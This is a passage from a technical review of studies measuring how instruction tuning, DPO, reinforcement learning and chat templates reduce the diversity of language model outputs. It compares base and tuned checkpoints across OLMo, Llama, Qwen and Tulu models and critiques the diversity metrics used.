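The score also mixes diversity with predictability. If the responses have nothing in common, $a_n$ is about equal to $\bar h$ and the score is $\bar h\,2^{-\bar h}$. This peaks at 0.53, at 1.44 bits per byte, and falls to 0.50 at 1 bit per byte and 0.35 at half a bit. A model that switches to more predictable wording can therefore get a much lower score even if its responses remain unrelated.

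On Tevet and Berant's data, the new measure tracked temperature better than Sentence-BERT on two of the three tasks. It distinguished varied sets from paraphrased ones better than distinct-n on some tasks and worse on others, but never better than Sentence-BERT. Its highest accuracy at this was 85%, on a larger collection of continuations of three-word prompts, compared with 90% for Sentence-BERT and 75% for distinct-n. Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing its results on this benchmark, so these results may overstate its performance. The paraphrased sets also tend to repeat unusually dramatic answers, which are surprising in themselves and make the surprise curve alone less reliable.

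The more relevant test for instruction tuning used the 7B version of OLMo 2. Khoriaty and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt from the base model and from each later stage, at a temperature of 1 with no nucleus cutoff and a limit of 100 tokens. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for testing assistants, and NoveltyBench, a benchmark for diversity. For each prompt, they cut all responses to the same number of bytes. The average scores, with Qwen2.5-3B as the scorer, were:

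| Training stage | AlpacaEval | NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 76% of the total drop on AlpacaEval and 63% on NoveltyBench. The same 7B model's branching factor also fell most at that stage. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, changed little on either set of prompts.

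Three features of the setup affect the size of the drop. The base model received plain prompts while the tuned models received theirs in a chat template, so part of the first drop may come from the template. The 100-token limit kept only the beginnings of long answers, where tuning narrows the choice of tokens most. Khoriaty and colleagues also cut every response to a common length, so they had to discard 111 of the 300 prompts because each had at least one response that was too short. The averages therefore leave out many questions with brief answers.

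More predictable wording could also explain part of the drop. The curves for all three tuned stages were below the base model's from the second response onward. Any gap at the first response reflects more predictable text, and only the further decline reflects similarity between responses. However, EAD and Sentence-BERT diversity showed the same loss on the same shortened responses, and embedding distances do not directly depend on how predictable each response is.

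## Comparing samples from base models, tuned models and the checkpoints between them

The most direct test of narrowing is to give a base model and its tuned version the same prompts, draw several responses to each prompt, and compare how much each model's responses differ from one another. Studies that do this mostly find that the tuned model's responses are more alike. Their results differ on how much diversity tuning removes and which training stage removes it, partly because they use different tasks and measures.

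### Stories from five pairs of models

*Mind the Gap* compared five pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo and OLMo 2. The prompts came from an online forum where one person posts a premise and others write stories about it. For each of 53 premises, every model wrote 50 stories of up to 500 tokens at a temperature of 1 with $p=0.95$. Base models often respond to a bare premise with repetitive text or something that isn't a story, so each prompt also contained the first 20 tokens of a human-written story, with a different opening for each of the 50 samples.

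The openings kept the base models on task, but the 50 samples therefore did not all have the same prompt. Different openings make stories differ more whichever model continues them, so the gap between base and tuned models might have been larger with a single prompt.

Even so, diversity fell in all five pairs on all three within-prompt measures: the Vendi score computed from embeddings, the same score computed from counts of one- to four-word sequences, and how widely the embeddings spread. The drop was smallest for Llama 3.1.

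The study also used precision and recall to compare the generated stories with the human ones. Precision is the share of generated stories that lie close to some human story in embedding space, and recall is the share of human stories that lie close to some generated one. Tuning raised precision and lowered recall, so the tuned models' stories more often resembled something a person had written but covered less of what people write.

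OLMo and OLMo 2 have public checkpoints after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both reduced diversity, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had little further effect. *Mind the Gap* attributes the gap mainly to DPO, because recall fell much more during DPO than during supervised fine-tuning. This conflicts with two earlier results for the same 7B version of OLMo 2. In those, supervised fine-tuning caused the larger drop in both the branching factor and the surprise-based score of Khoriaty and colleagues. The choice of measure could explain part of the conflict. Recall measures coverage of human stories, and that coverage can fall even if a model's own stories vary as much as before.

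### Short factual answers

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) put 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to the base and tuned versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1. Liu grouped answers whose two-character sequences overlapped by at least 40%. The base model's answers formed 9.26 groups per question on average, and the tuned model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned model.

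The size of this gap depends heavily on answer length. The main comparison apparently stopped every answer after 40 tokens. When Liu raised the limit for the tuned model on 50 of the questions, the number of groups rose:

| Token limit | Groups per ten answers | Questions with a single group |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.02 | 32% |
| 100 | 7.46 | 10% |
| 200 | 8.30 | 8% |

Ten answers can form at most ten groups, so at 200 tokens the gap between the two models could be at most 1.7 groups, compared with 5.7 in the main result. Longer answers have more room to differ in wording, even if they make the same point. The tuned model clearly begins its answers in fewer ways, but the main result's ratio of 9.26 to 3.58 groups doesn't apply to its full-length answers.

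The grouping rule matters just as much. For the tuned version of Mistral 7B, only 1% of the 200 questions had answers that all fell into one group by character overlap. When Liu grouped answers by embeddings instead, 78% of 50 questions had a single group at a similarity cutoff of 0.85, and 14% did at 0.90. A second embedding model gave 92% and 52%, but the number of groups per question was almost uncorrelated between the two models (0.03). Liu regards this as independent confirmation that the answers are alike, but it also means that the two models can't reliably identify which questions have collapsed. The comparisons between base and tuned models all use character overlap, so the high embedding figures don't show how much of the similarity is due to tuning.

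A further check is hard to reconcile with the main result. On 30 questions, with a character-overlap cutoff of 60%, the same tuned Mistral model's samples all fell into a single group 63% of the time. This cutoff is stricter than the main one and should have produced more groups, but it produced fewer, so the settings or the calculation must have differed. The direction of the Qwen3 result is plausible, but the exact numbers need replication.

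Liu also compared training stages in two other model families:

| Groups per ten answers | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tulu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Zephyr's last stage was DPO, while Tulu 3 had both DPO and reinforcement learning. Liu identifies DPO as the main cause because the number of Zephyr questions with a single group rose from 0 out of 200 to 3 (1.5%) after supervised fine-tuning and 8 (4%) after DPO. But the two stages had almost the same effect on Zephyr's average number of groups, and in Tulu 3 the later stages reversed most of the drop. Token entropy supports Liu's reading better, since it fell in the Zephyr models from 1.175 nats to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.776 after DPO.

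### Explanations of multiple-choice answers

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) studied how models explain an answer. They used three pairs of models (Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and CommonsenseQA. For each question, a model chose an answer and then wrote five explanations for it.

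Overlap between the explanations, measured by self-BLEU, increased in all nine combinations of model and test. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell in six and rose in three. Because a tuned model may choose a different answer or write at a different length, Proskurina and colleagues repeated the comparison on the CommonsenseQA questions where both versions chose the same answer, after cutting the explanations to matching lengths. The table gives the change from base to tuned model, with diversity between explanations defined as one minus self-BLEU:

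| Model | Diversity between explanations: all questions | Same answer and length | Distinct two-word sequences: all questions | Same answer and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.080 | −0.036 | −0.034 | −0.001 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.088 | −0.069 | +0.031 | +0.050 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.041 | −0.012 | +0.022 | +0.053 |

Explanations still became more alike under these controls, but the drop in diversity shrank by more than half for Qwen and by about 70% for Llama. Much of the apparent loss in those two pairs therefore came from differences in the chosen answer, the length or the set of questions. Even with the controls, the two measures gave conflicting results for Mistral and Llama, whose tuned models used more varied word pairs but wrote explanations that overlapped more with one another.

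Tuning also concentrated the models' answer probabilities on fewer options in all nine cases, although accuracy often changed little. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU went from 71.8% to 71.7%, while the entropy of its answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.43 to 0.13. The average gap between the probability it assigned to its chosen answer and its actual accuracy grew from 4 to 21 percentage points, and it also grew in all the other cases. The sharpening that makes a model's samples more alike can therefore make its probabilities less accurate. However, when the models were asked to state their confidence as a number, the tuned models' stated confidence was closer to their actual accuracy than the base models' was in six of the nine cases.

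### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks have a known ideal distribution, so samples can be compared with it without deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) used several such tasks to compare Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions. These were Meta's own version and three successive checkpoints of Tulu 3, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning.

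When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favored 7. Their answers were roughly ten times further from a uniform distribution than the base models' answers, by a standard statistic. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing preference.

The result changed when the models were prompted for ten random numbers at once. At 70 billion parameters, the numbers from all three Tulu models were then closer to uniform overall than the base model's, because the tuned models avoided repeats. Ten independent draws from 11 numbers contain about three repeats on average, and a sequence with none should occur only about once in 650 tries. Every tuned model produced sequences with no repeats more often than any other kind, while the base models most often produced three repeats, as a true random process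 does. A tuned model can therefore produce a varied list within one response, even though it generates the list less randomly.

In the two games, the model played against an opponent that could see its probabilities and always countered its most likely move. In rock paper scissors, the model loses whenever it makes that move. In hide-and-seek, it loses whenever it hides in its most likely place. The loss rate therefore estimates the average probability of the model's favorite option:

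| Loss rate | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 33% | 33% | 14% | 14% |
| Base model | 48% | 49% | 33% | 25% |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 48% | 59% | 47% |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 58% | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Tulu 3, final | 61% | 56% | 78% | 67% |
| Meta's tuned version | 58% | 67% | 57% | 69% |

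In hide-and-seek, supervised fine-tuning raised the loss rate by 26 and 22 points at the two sizes, DPO by another 16 and 18, and reinforcement learning by 2 or 3. In rock paper scissors, supervised fine-tuning had little effect and DPO had a larger one. At 70 billion parameters, the supervised model was slightly less predictable than the base model. The base model still had the better overall score, but only because it won more of the rounds it didn't lose. So the training stage that makes a model more predictable by the largest amount can differ between two simple games, even with the same checkpoints.

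Liu found that the final Tulu 3 8B model gave nearly as many differently worded answers to TruthfulQA questions as its base model did. In hide-and-seek, the Tulu 3 model of the same size chose its most common hiding place 78% of the time, compared with 33% for the base model. The results probably differ because answers to a question can vary in wording while making the same point, whereas a choice of hiding place has no wording to vary.

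In the poetry test, West and Potts had people compare four-line poems on four topics, with five poems each from the 70B base model and two tuned versions. For every topic, people judged one of the base model's poems the most original and one of a tuned model's the most pleasant. Their overall preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If preference data follows the same pattern, training on it would favor conventional poems. However, the test measured how original people found individual poems, not how much the five poems from each model differed.

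### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues followed one base model, the 7B version of Olmo 3, through three kinds of post-training:

- Think, with three checkpoints, learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning data came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- Instruct, also with three checkpoints, answers directly. Its supervised fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources and contained no reasoning traces.
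- RL-Zero, with six models, skips supervised fine-tuning and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The six differ in what training rewards and for how long it runs.

With the base model, that makes 13 checkpoints. Each gave 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, coding, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For the Think models, the comparison covers only the final answers, without the reasoning. The table shows the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

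| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | – | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's drop in diversity happened during supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct's happened mainly over two stages. By Vendi score, 16 responses from the base model were about as diverse as 3.4 completely different ones, and 16 from either final model were about as diverse as 1.8.

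Supervised fine-tuning for the model in the Instruct row started from Think, which had already been through its own supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the base model. Diversity was therefore 100% for the base model, 38% after the first round of supervised fine-tuning, 62% after the second, 39% after DPO and 34% at the end. The second round raised diversity, as the theory predicts when the new training data is more varied than the model's outputs.

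How much came back depended on the task. These are the embedding diversities for five of the 15:

| Task | Base | Think, supervised | Instruct, supervised | Instruct, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.132 | 0.057 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 | 0.115 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Questions on values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.090 |
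| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.202 |

The second round restored almost 90% of the lost diversity on TruthfulQA and 85% on algebra, but only about 12% on stories and 13% on questions about values. The broader data helped least on the tasks where variety is most desirable. Later training, mostly DPO, then undid the recovery on the first three tasks.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which diversity falls depends on the training data as well as the method. They suggest that DPO did little to Think because supervised fine-tuning had left little diversity to remove. That explains only part of the difference, since DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity but more than a third of Instruct's. The two models also used different preference data, and Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. Because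 the training runs also differ in their teachers, reasoning traces and starting points, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

The stage averages also hide cases where diversity rose. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased Instruct's diversity by 21% of the base model's level, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37%. For Think, reinforcement learning raised diversity slightly on most tasks.

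RL-Zero's 93% shows that reinforcement learning does not have to narrow a model much. But RL-Zero changed the base model much less than the full recipes did. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% of problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A GPT model judging pairs of stories picked RL-Zero's over the base model's only about half the time.

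Where reinforcement learning did change behavior, diversity sometimes fell sharply. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the RL-Zero model trained on a mixture of rewards beat the base model in 77% of comparisons but kept only 49% of the base model's diversity. Two other variants also lost almost half their diversity on Alpaca, without a comparable gain in quality. So high average diversity across 15 tasks is not evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity in the tasks it improves.

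### More varied words in more similar stories

Karouzos and colleagues compared the base model with the final Think model on story prompts. EAD, the length-adjusted share of distinct word sequences, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

| Model | EAD on stories | Embedding diversity on stories |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Think, supervised fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.24 |
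| Think, final | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Instruct, final | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| RL-Zero, six models | 0.29–0.40 | 0.52–0.55 |

Karouzos and colleagues explain that tuned models express the same content in varied vocabulary and phrasing. This could account for a high score in the tuned models, but it does not explain why the base model's score is so low, since sixteen stories with little in common should contain many different word sequences.

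The likely reason is that each of the base model's responses repeats itself. EAD here is the average over sequences of one to five tokens. Longer sequences give at least about as many distinct items as shorter ones, so an average of 0.23 means the score for three-token sequences can't have been much above 0.38. Ordinary prose repeats far fewer three-token sequences than that. The responses' embeddings are far apart, which makes it more likely that many responses looped, each on different material, than that they mainly repeated one another.

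Three other results fit this explanation. *Mind the Gap* also reports that base models were prone to repetitive text. The largest increases in EAD after tuning were mostly on tasks with long responses, where a loop has the most room to continue, and the generation limit was more than 32,000 tokens. When Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model at its recommended temperature of 1 instead of 0.6, its EAD on stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36, while embedding diversity rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. Low temperatures encourage loops, so part of the increase in EAD after tuning comes from the sampling settings, but they can't explain all of it because 0.36 is still far below 0.80. A direct test would measure repetition within each response, which the published averages do not allow.

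The simplest form of the problem appears with single words. Let $V(y_k)$ be the set of different words in response $k$, and $N_k$ its length. The share of different words in all $K$ responses together is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{\left|\bigcup_k V(y_k)\right|}{\sum_k N_k}=\frac{\sum_k |V(y_k)|}{\sum_k N_k}\times\frac{\left|\bigcup_k V(y_k)\right|}{\sum_k |V(y_k)|}$$

The first factor measures variety within responses. The second measures how little vocabulary the responses share, and it ranges from $1/K$ to 1. Suppose a base model writes four 50-word responses. Each repeats its own sentence of five distinct words ten times, and no two responses share a word. The first factor is 20/200, or 0.1, and the second is 1. A tuned model also writes four 50-word responses, but they all tell the same story in different wording. Each uses 40 distinct words, and together they use 100, so the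 first factor is 0.8 and the second is 0.625. The product is 0.1 for the base model and 0.5 for the tuned model, which makes the tuned model look five times as diverse even though its responses have more in common.

Pooled unigram novelty has the same weakness, because removing the prompt's words from each set leaves both factors in place. A model that stops looping gains new words even if it writes the same story every time. A drop in the word count can therefore reflect a real drop in diversity, but an increase after tuning is weak evidence of greater diversity unless the two factors are reported separately, for responses of equal length.

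This also limits the claim by Karouzos and colleagues that the collapse is "semantic, not lexical". After tuning, wording becomes more similar between responses, though it may become less repetitive within each one. In *Mind the Gap*, the Vendi score based on word sequences fell in all five pairs. In the multiple-choice explanations of Proskurina and colleagues, self-BLEU, which is higher when responses share more wording, rose in all nine cases.

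### Differences in prompts and decoding

To separate the effect of the chat template from that of the weights, *Mind the Gap* also gave the tuned models the base models' completion prompt. The tuned models' outputs were less diverse than the base models' even without the template, so the weights account for part of the gap. Adding the template usually lowered diversity further, though it did not lower the variety of word sequences in Llama 3.1's outputs. Neither prompt is neutral, since the completion prompt suits a base model but is not a tuned model's usual format. Comparing the models under both prompts at least gives a range for the gap.

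Reasoning before an answer is another difference in format. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed it in the Think models by inserting an empty reasoning block, and report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their results support this for mathematics but not for summarization. On GSM8K, diversity was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without. On summaries of Reddit posts, suppressing reasoning raised diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and on the two news datasets diversity roughly doubled. However, the share of Reddit summaries that a GPT model preferred to the reference dropped from 38% to 13%, so some of the recovered diversity may consist of bad summaries. The suppression also puts the models in a situation they were not trained for. Still, the format of the answer affects diversity on some tasks, so the weights do not entirely determine the collapse.

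In the Olmo 3 study, the base model's average embedding diversity was 0.37 at its recommended settings and 0.32 at the settings shared by all models. Both are far above the final models' 0.11 and 0.12, so the base model is more diverse with either choice of settings, though the size of the gap changes. Liu tested tuned Qwen3-14B at different temperatures, with five samples for each of 50 questions. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 made the answers more varied, but all five still fell into one group for 38% of questions, down from 62%.

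Researchers also have to decide how to handle responses that don't do the task. West and Potts discarded answers that did not contain a valid number and kept sampling until they had 1,500 valid ones from each model. This keeps irrelevant text from making a base model look more diverse. Measuring embedding distances on open-ended tasks does not exclude such text, so a base model that drifts into an advertisement or a list of links scores as more diverse than one that answers the question.

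### Chat models without a public base model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their leading models only in tuned form, but researchers can still measure how similar these models' answers are. NoveltyBench samples several answers to prompts that have many good ones. Infinity-Chat is a set of open-ended questions like those people ask chatbots. Karouzos and colleagues cite the paper that introduced it, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that tuned models of many families and sizes give very similar outputs. They also cite work that found less variety in language models' answers than in basic web search results.

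Such results matter to users, who get the deployed model's answers whatever made them similar, but the results don't measure the effect of tuning. A base model may already favor one answer, as Llama 3.1 did with the number 7. Two companies' models may resemble each other because they trained on the same web pages, hired raters with similar tastes, or learned from the outputs of the same earlier model. If one chatbot scores lower on diversity than another, its post-training may have removed more, or its base model may have had less to begin with.

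Hidden instructions, safety filters and fixed sampling settings, as well as the weights, can make a deployed chatbot's answers more uniform. Liu notes that commercial models may refuse some questions in nearly the same words each time, which would raise the measured similarity regardless of how many answers the models could give. Testing a model through its public interface cannot separate these causes.

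Alibaba has released the base version of Qwen3-14B but no checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning alone, so Liu could measure the total change from tuning but not how much each stage contributed. The same limits apply to perplexity. Measuring whether tuning made a model worse at predicting human text also requires token probabilities from both versions, which samples from a chatbot don't provide.

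## Training experiments that change one suspected cause

Released models usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing their outputs rarely shows what caused a loss of diversity. Researchers can narrow down the cause by training or prompting models themselves and changing one element, such as the reward stage, chat template, training data or objective. Few of these experiments change only one thing, and the remaining differences limit what researchers can conclude from each.

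### The reward stage

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran an early controlled test of RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning on about 120,000 posts with reference summaries, then by RLHF with a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. Summaries of the same post were much less diverse after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone, by both EAD and embedding distance. Diversity scores based on logical contradiction did not clearly differ.

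Both versions shared a starting point, prompts and sampling settings, so the RLHF stage caused the drop. That stage adds both a reward model and a method of training against it. To separate their effects, Kirk and colleagues tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the supervised model writes 16 summaries and the same reward model picks one, with no change to the language model's weights. By EAD and embedding distance, best-of-16 summaries of different posts were at least as diverse as the supervised model's, while RLHF summaries were slightly less diverse. The reward model's preferences alone therefore don't explain the loss across prompts. The published comparison for several summaries of one post, where the drop was much larger, doesn't include best-of-16.

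Kirk and colleagues also raised the coefficient of the KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to the more diverse supervised model. The summaries got worse, as expected, but within-prompt diversity fell as well. With a strong enough penalty, the optimum is the supervised model, so diversity should eventually have recovered. The result suggests that training did not reach the optimum, at least for the coefficients they tried.

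On general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference in diversity between the supervised and RLHF stages. They suspect this is because the diversity measures suit short outputs and the RLHF responses were longer. The training data may also explain the result. The supervised model for this task learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF, so it may have copied much of that model's reduced diversity before its own RLHF stage began.

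The main comparison starts from a supervised model, so it doesn't measure how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, followed a series of models through every step of a controlled pipeline. It distinguished the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of whole outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affected the two differently. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as evidence that the reward step reduces diversity in creative tasks. Which stage was responsible therefore depended on the measure, as it later did for OLMo 2.

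### The chat template

The simplest test of the chat template's effect on diversity keeps the weights fixed and changes only the prompt. Yun and colleagues ran this test on five tuned models and nine tasks, which included answering questions, finishing stories and recommending books. The bare instruction produced more diverse output than the full template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When they asked a model for a random news story 1,024 times, the bare instruction produced headlines about sports, health, politics and other topics, while the template produced mostly science headlines.

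To find out which part of the template matters, they tested four prompts on three models and three tasks:

- The full template has the model's own special tokens and role labels.
- The fake template keeps that layout but replaces the special tokens with meaningless ones.
- The minimal dialogue has only the plain words "user" and "assistant".
- The bare instruction has no labels or markers.

The bare instruction gave the highest diversity. The minimal dialogue gave more diversity than either template but much less than the bare instruction. The plain layout of a conversation is therefore enough to cause much of the narrowing, even without particular special tokens. The template also lowered the entropy of the next-token distribution, which Yun and colleagues tracked over the first 50 tokens of responses to 128 instructions.

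Raising the temperature increased diversity under both kinds of prompt, but much less under the template, so it did not remove the effect. Asking the model to be creative while keeping the template had mixed results. Embedding diversity on explanatory questions rose from 0.16 to 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the bare instruction, but on longer stories it rose only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48. The variety of book recommendations fell by more than half.

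A bare instruction also differs from what the tuned model saw in training, and unfamiliar input can itself make output more varied. To deal with this, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same instruction dataset in different formats. The diversity column averages their embedding scores over the six question and story tasks, and GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems:

| Format in training | Format in testing | Diversity | GSM8K accuracy |
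|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.42 | 39% |
| Template | Bare instruction | 0.52 | 24% |
| Bare instruction | Bare instruction | 0.51 | 44% |
| Template, plus one third unformatted text | Template | 0.43 | 40% |

The model that never saw a template was about 22% more diverse than the model that used one in both training and inference, and it did no worse at mathematics. Since the base model and the dataset were the same, this is good evidence that the template causes some of the loss of diversity. Adding unformatted text to the training data hardly increased diversity, and neither did choosing at random among several chat templates. Yun and colleagues attribute the second result to the role labels and turns that all the templates share.

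The average combines tasks with different results. On two sets of very short stories, training without the template raised diversity by only 9% and 4%, while giving a bare instruction to the template-trained model raised it by 30% and 21%. Most of the extra diversity from the bare instruction on those tasks therefore came from the mismatch between training and testing, which also explains the drop in mathematics accuracy. The experiment doesn't include the base model's diversity either, so it cannot show how much of the total diversity loss is due to the template.

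Other evidence suggests that the tuned weights themselves reduce diversity. *Mind the Gap* found that tuned models were less diverse than base models even with a plain completion prompt. In the study by Yun and colleagues, differences between the tuned models sometimes had a larger effect than the template. On four of the six question and story tasks, the Tulu 3 model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, gave more varied output with its template than any of the other four models gave without theirs.

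Karouzos and colleagues also trace the collapse to the weights, but they suppressed the reasoning rather than the role markers, so their test provides only indirect evidence about the template. It also shows that changing the format can produce unhelpful variety. Without reasoning, the contradiction-based score on GSM8K rose from 0.70 to 0.87, which they attribute to a wider range of wrong answers.

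The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A template affects a model's answers only because training has linked it to a way of answering, so that link is also stored in the weights. Removing the template can avoid some of the learned narrowing, but not all of it.

### The variety of the training data

If supervised fine-tuning copies the spread of its data, as theory predicts, changing only that spread should change the spread of the output. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested this with SimpleStories, a synthetic collection of 2 million short stories labeled by topic, persona and other attributes. They built training sets of about 200,000 stories each, some spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics and others covering 8, 12 or 23 personas. They then fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set and had a larger model label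 the topics and personas of the generated stories. Narrower training sets led to narrower output. Because the number of examples, the model and the training method stayed the same, this is the most direct evidence that narrow data causes narrow output.

Real instruction data has no such labels, so Springer and colleagues looked at how closely models fit the data as they varied model size, training settings, training time and the number of examples. Models that predicted held-out instruction responses better wrote less diverse stories, and training on more examples lowered diversity further. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports a related pattern in mathematics and similar tasks, where the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds soon falls as supervised fine-tuning makes a model's first attempt more accurate.

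*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* seems to contradict this, because more data made most of its models more diverse. The study fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three opinion surveys and compared how often two of a model's answers matched with how often two people's answers did. Before training, three of the models gave answers that matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's. After about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Fitting the survey data made these three models more diverse because people's answers varied more than the models' outputs did. Instruction tuning has the opposite effect because instruction responses vary less than a base model's output. Even varied data can reduce diversity when there is little of it. The fourth model's ratio started near 1, rose as high as 2.2 early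 in training, and then fell back to near 1.

The same paper proves a bound that connects diversity with perplexity. Let $C(p)$ be the chance that two samples from the target distribution $p$ match, and $C(q)$ the same for the model. Then

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\leq\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where the KL divergence, in nats, is the model's excess loss on the target text. An excess of 0.01 nats allows a difference of at most 0.1. This is useful for a one-word survey answer but not for a long response, because the excess adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token response has an excess of 2 nats, and the bound no longer rules anything out.

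Closer fit may also explain how model size affects diversity. Springer and colleagues had base and tuned models of several sizes write stories that began "Once upon a time". They used another model to label each story on eight attributes, such as location, genre and the main character's name, and measured diversity as the average entropy of those labels. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models were more diverse, but larger tuned models were less diverse. Springer and colleagues argue that a larger base model covers more of its pretraining text, while a larger tuned model matches the narrow instruction data more closely. Asking for several stories at once raised diversity, but the tuned models remained less diverse than the base models.

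These public models can't isolate the effect of size, so Springer and colleagues also trained three sizes of model themselves with the same instruction data:

| Story diversity | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Fine-tuning with annotations | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

The base models again became more diverse with size, but the diversity of the ordinary tuned models stayed about the same. The gap between them grew from 1.38 to 1.83 and then shrank slightly to 1.68. These runs are only weak evidence that larger models lose more diversity, and they cover a much smaller range of sizes than the public families do.

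The annotations in the last row are a way to learn from instruction data without copying its narrow choice of content. Springer and colleagues split a response into what it is about, $z$, and how it is written given that content:

$$P^*(y\mid x)=\sum_z R^*(z\mid x)\,Q^*(y\mid x,z)$$

$R^*$ is the spread of content in the instruction data, and $Q^*$ is its way of writing. Suppose a base model would set a story in any of 16 equally likely places, which is 4 bits of entropy, but the stories in the instruction data use only two of them equally often. Ordinary fine-tuning that fits perfectly would reduce the choice of place to 1 bit. Springer and colleagues want to learn $Q^*$ but keep the base model's $R$, with its 4 bits. They do this in three steps:

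1. Before pretraining, another model reads each chunk of a document and lists its topic, setting, people and similar details as short tags. The new model trains on the tags followed by the chunk, so it learns to predict varied tags from the preceding text.
2. During instruction tuning, the model sees the prompt, tags that describe the response, and the response itself. The training loss counts only the response tokens, so training doesn't directly reward the model for predicting the narrow set of tags in the instruction data. (A small exception for 0.3% of examples keeps the tag format stable.)
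3. When someone uses the model, it first generates tags and then writes a response that follows them. The evaluation discards the tags.

This closed about 85% of the diversity gap between the base model and the ordinary tuned model at 2.5 billion parameters, and 73% and 56% at the smaller sizes. Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was within about 1.4 points of ordinary tuning at every size. In the SimpleStories experiment, the variety of personas in the output hardly depended on the variety in the fine-tuning data, and the variety of topics depended on it much less than before.

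The method also changes pretraining and adds a planning step, so Springer and colleagues removed each part in turn. When the model generated responses without tags, diversity fell to 6.26, 6.48 and 7.01, about the level of ordinary fine-tuning. With tags only during instruction tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method. Most of the gain therefore requires both parts. The first result also shows that responses generated directly from the prompt still lose diversity, and that the preserved diversity comes from the choice of tags.

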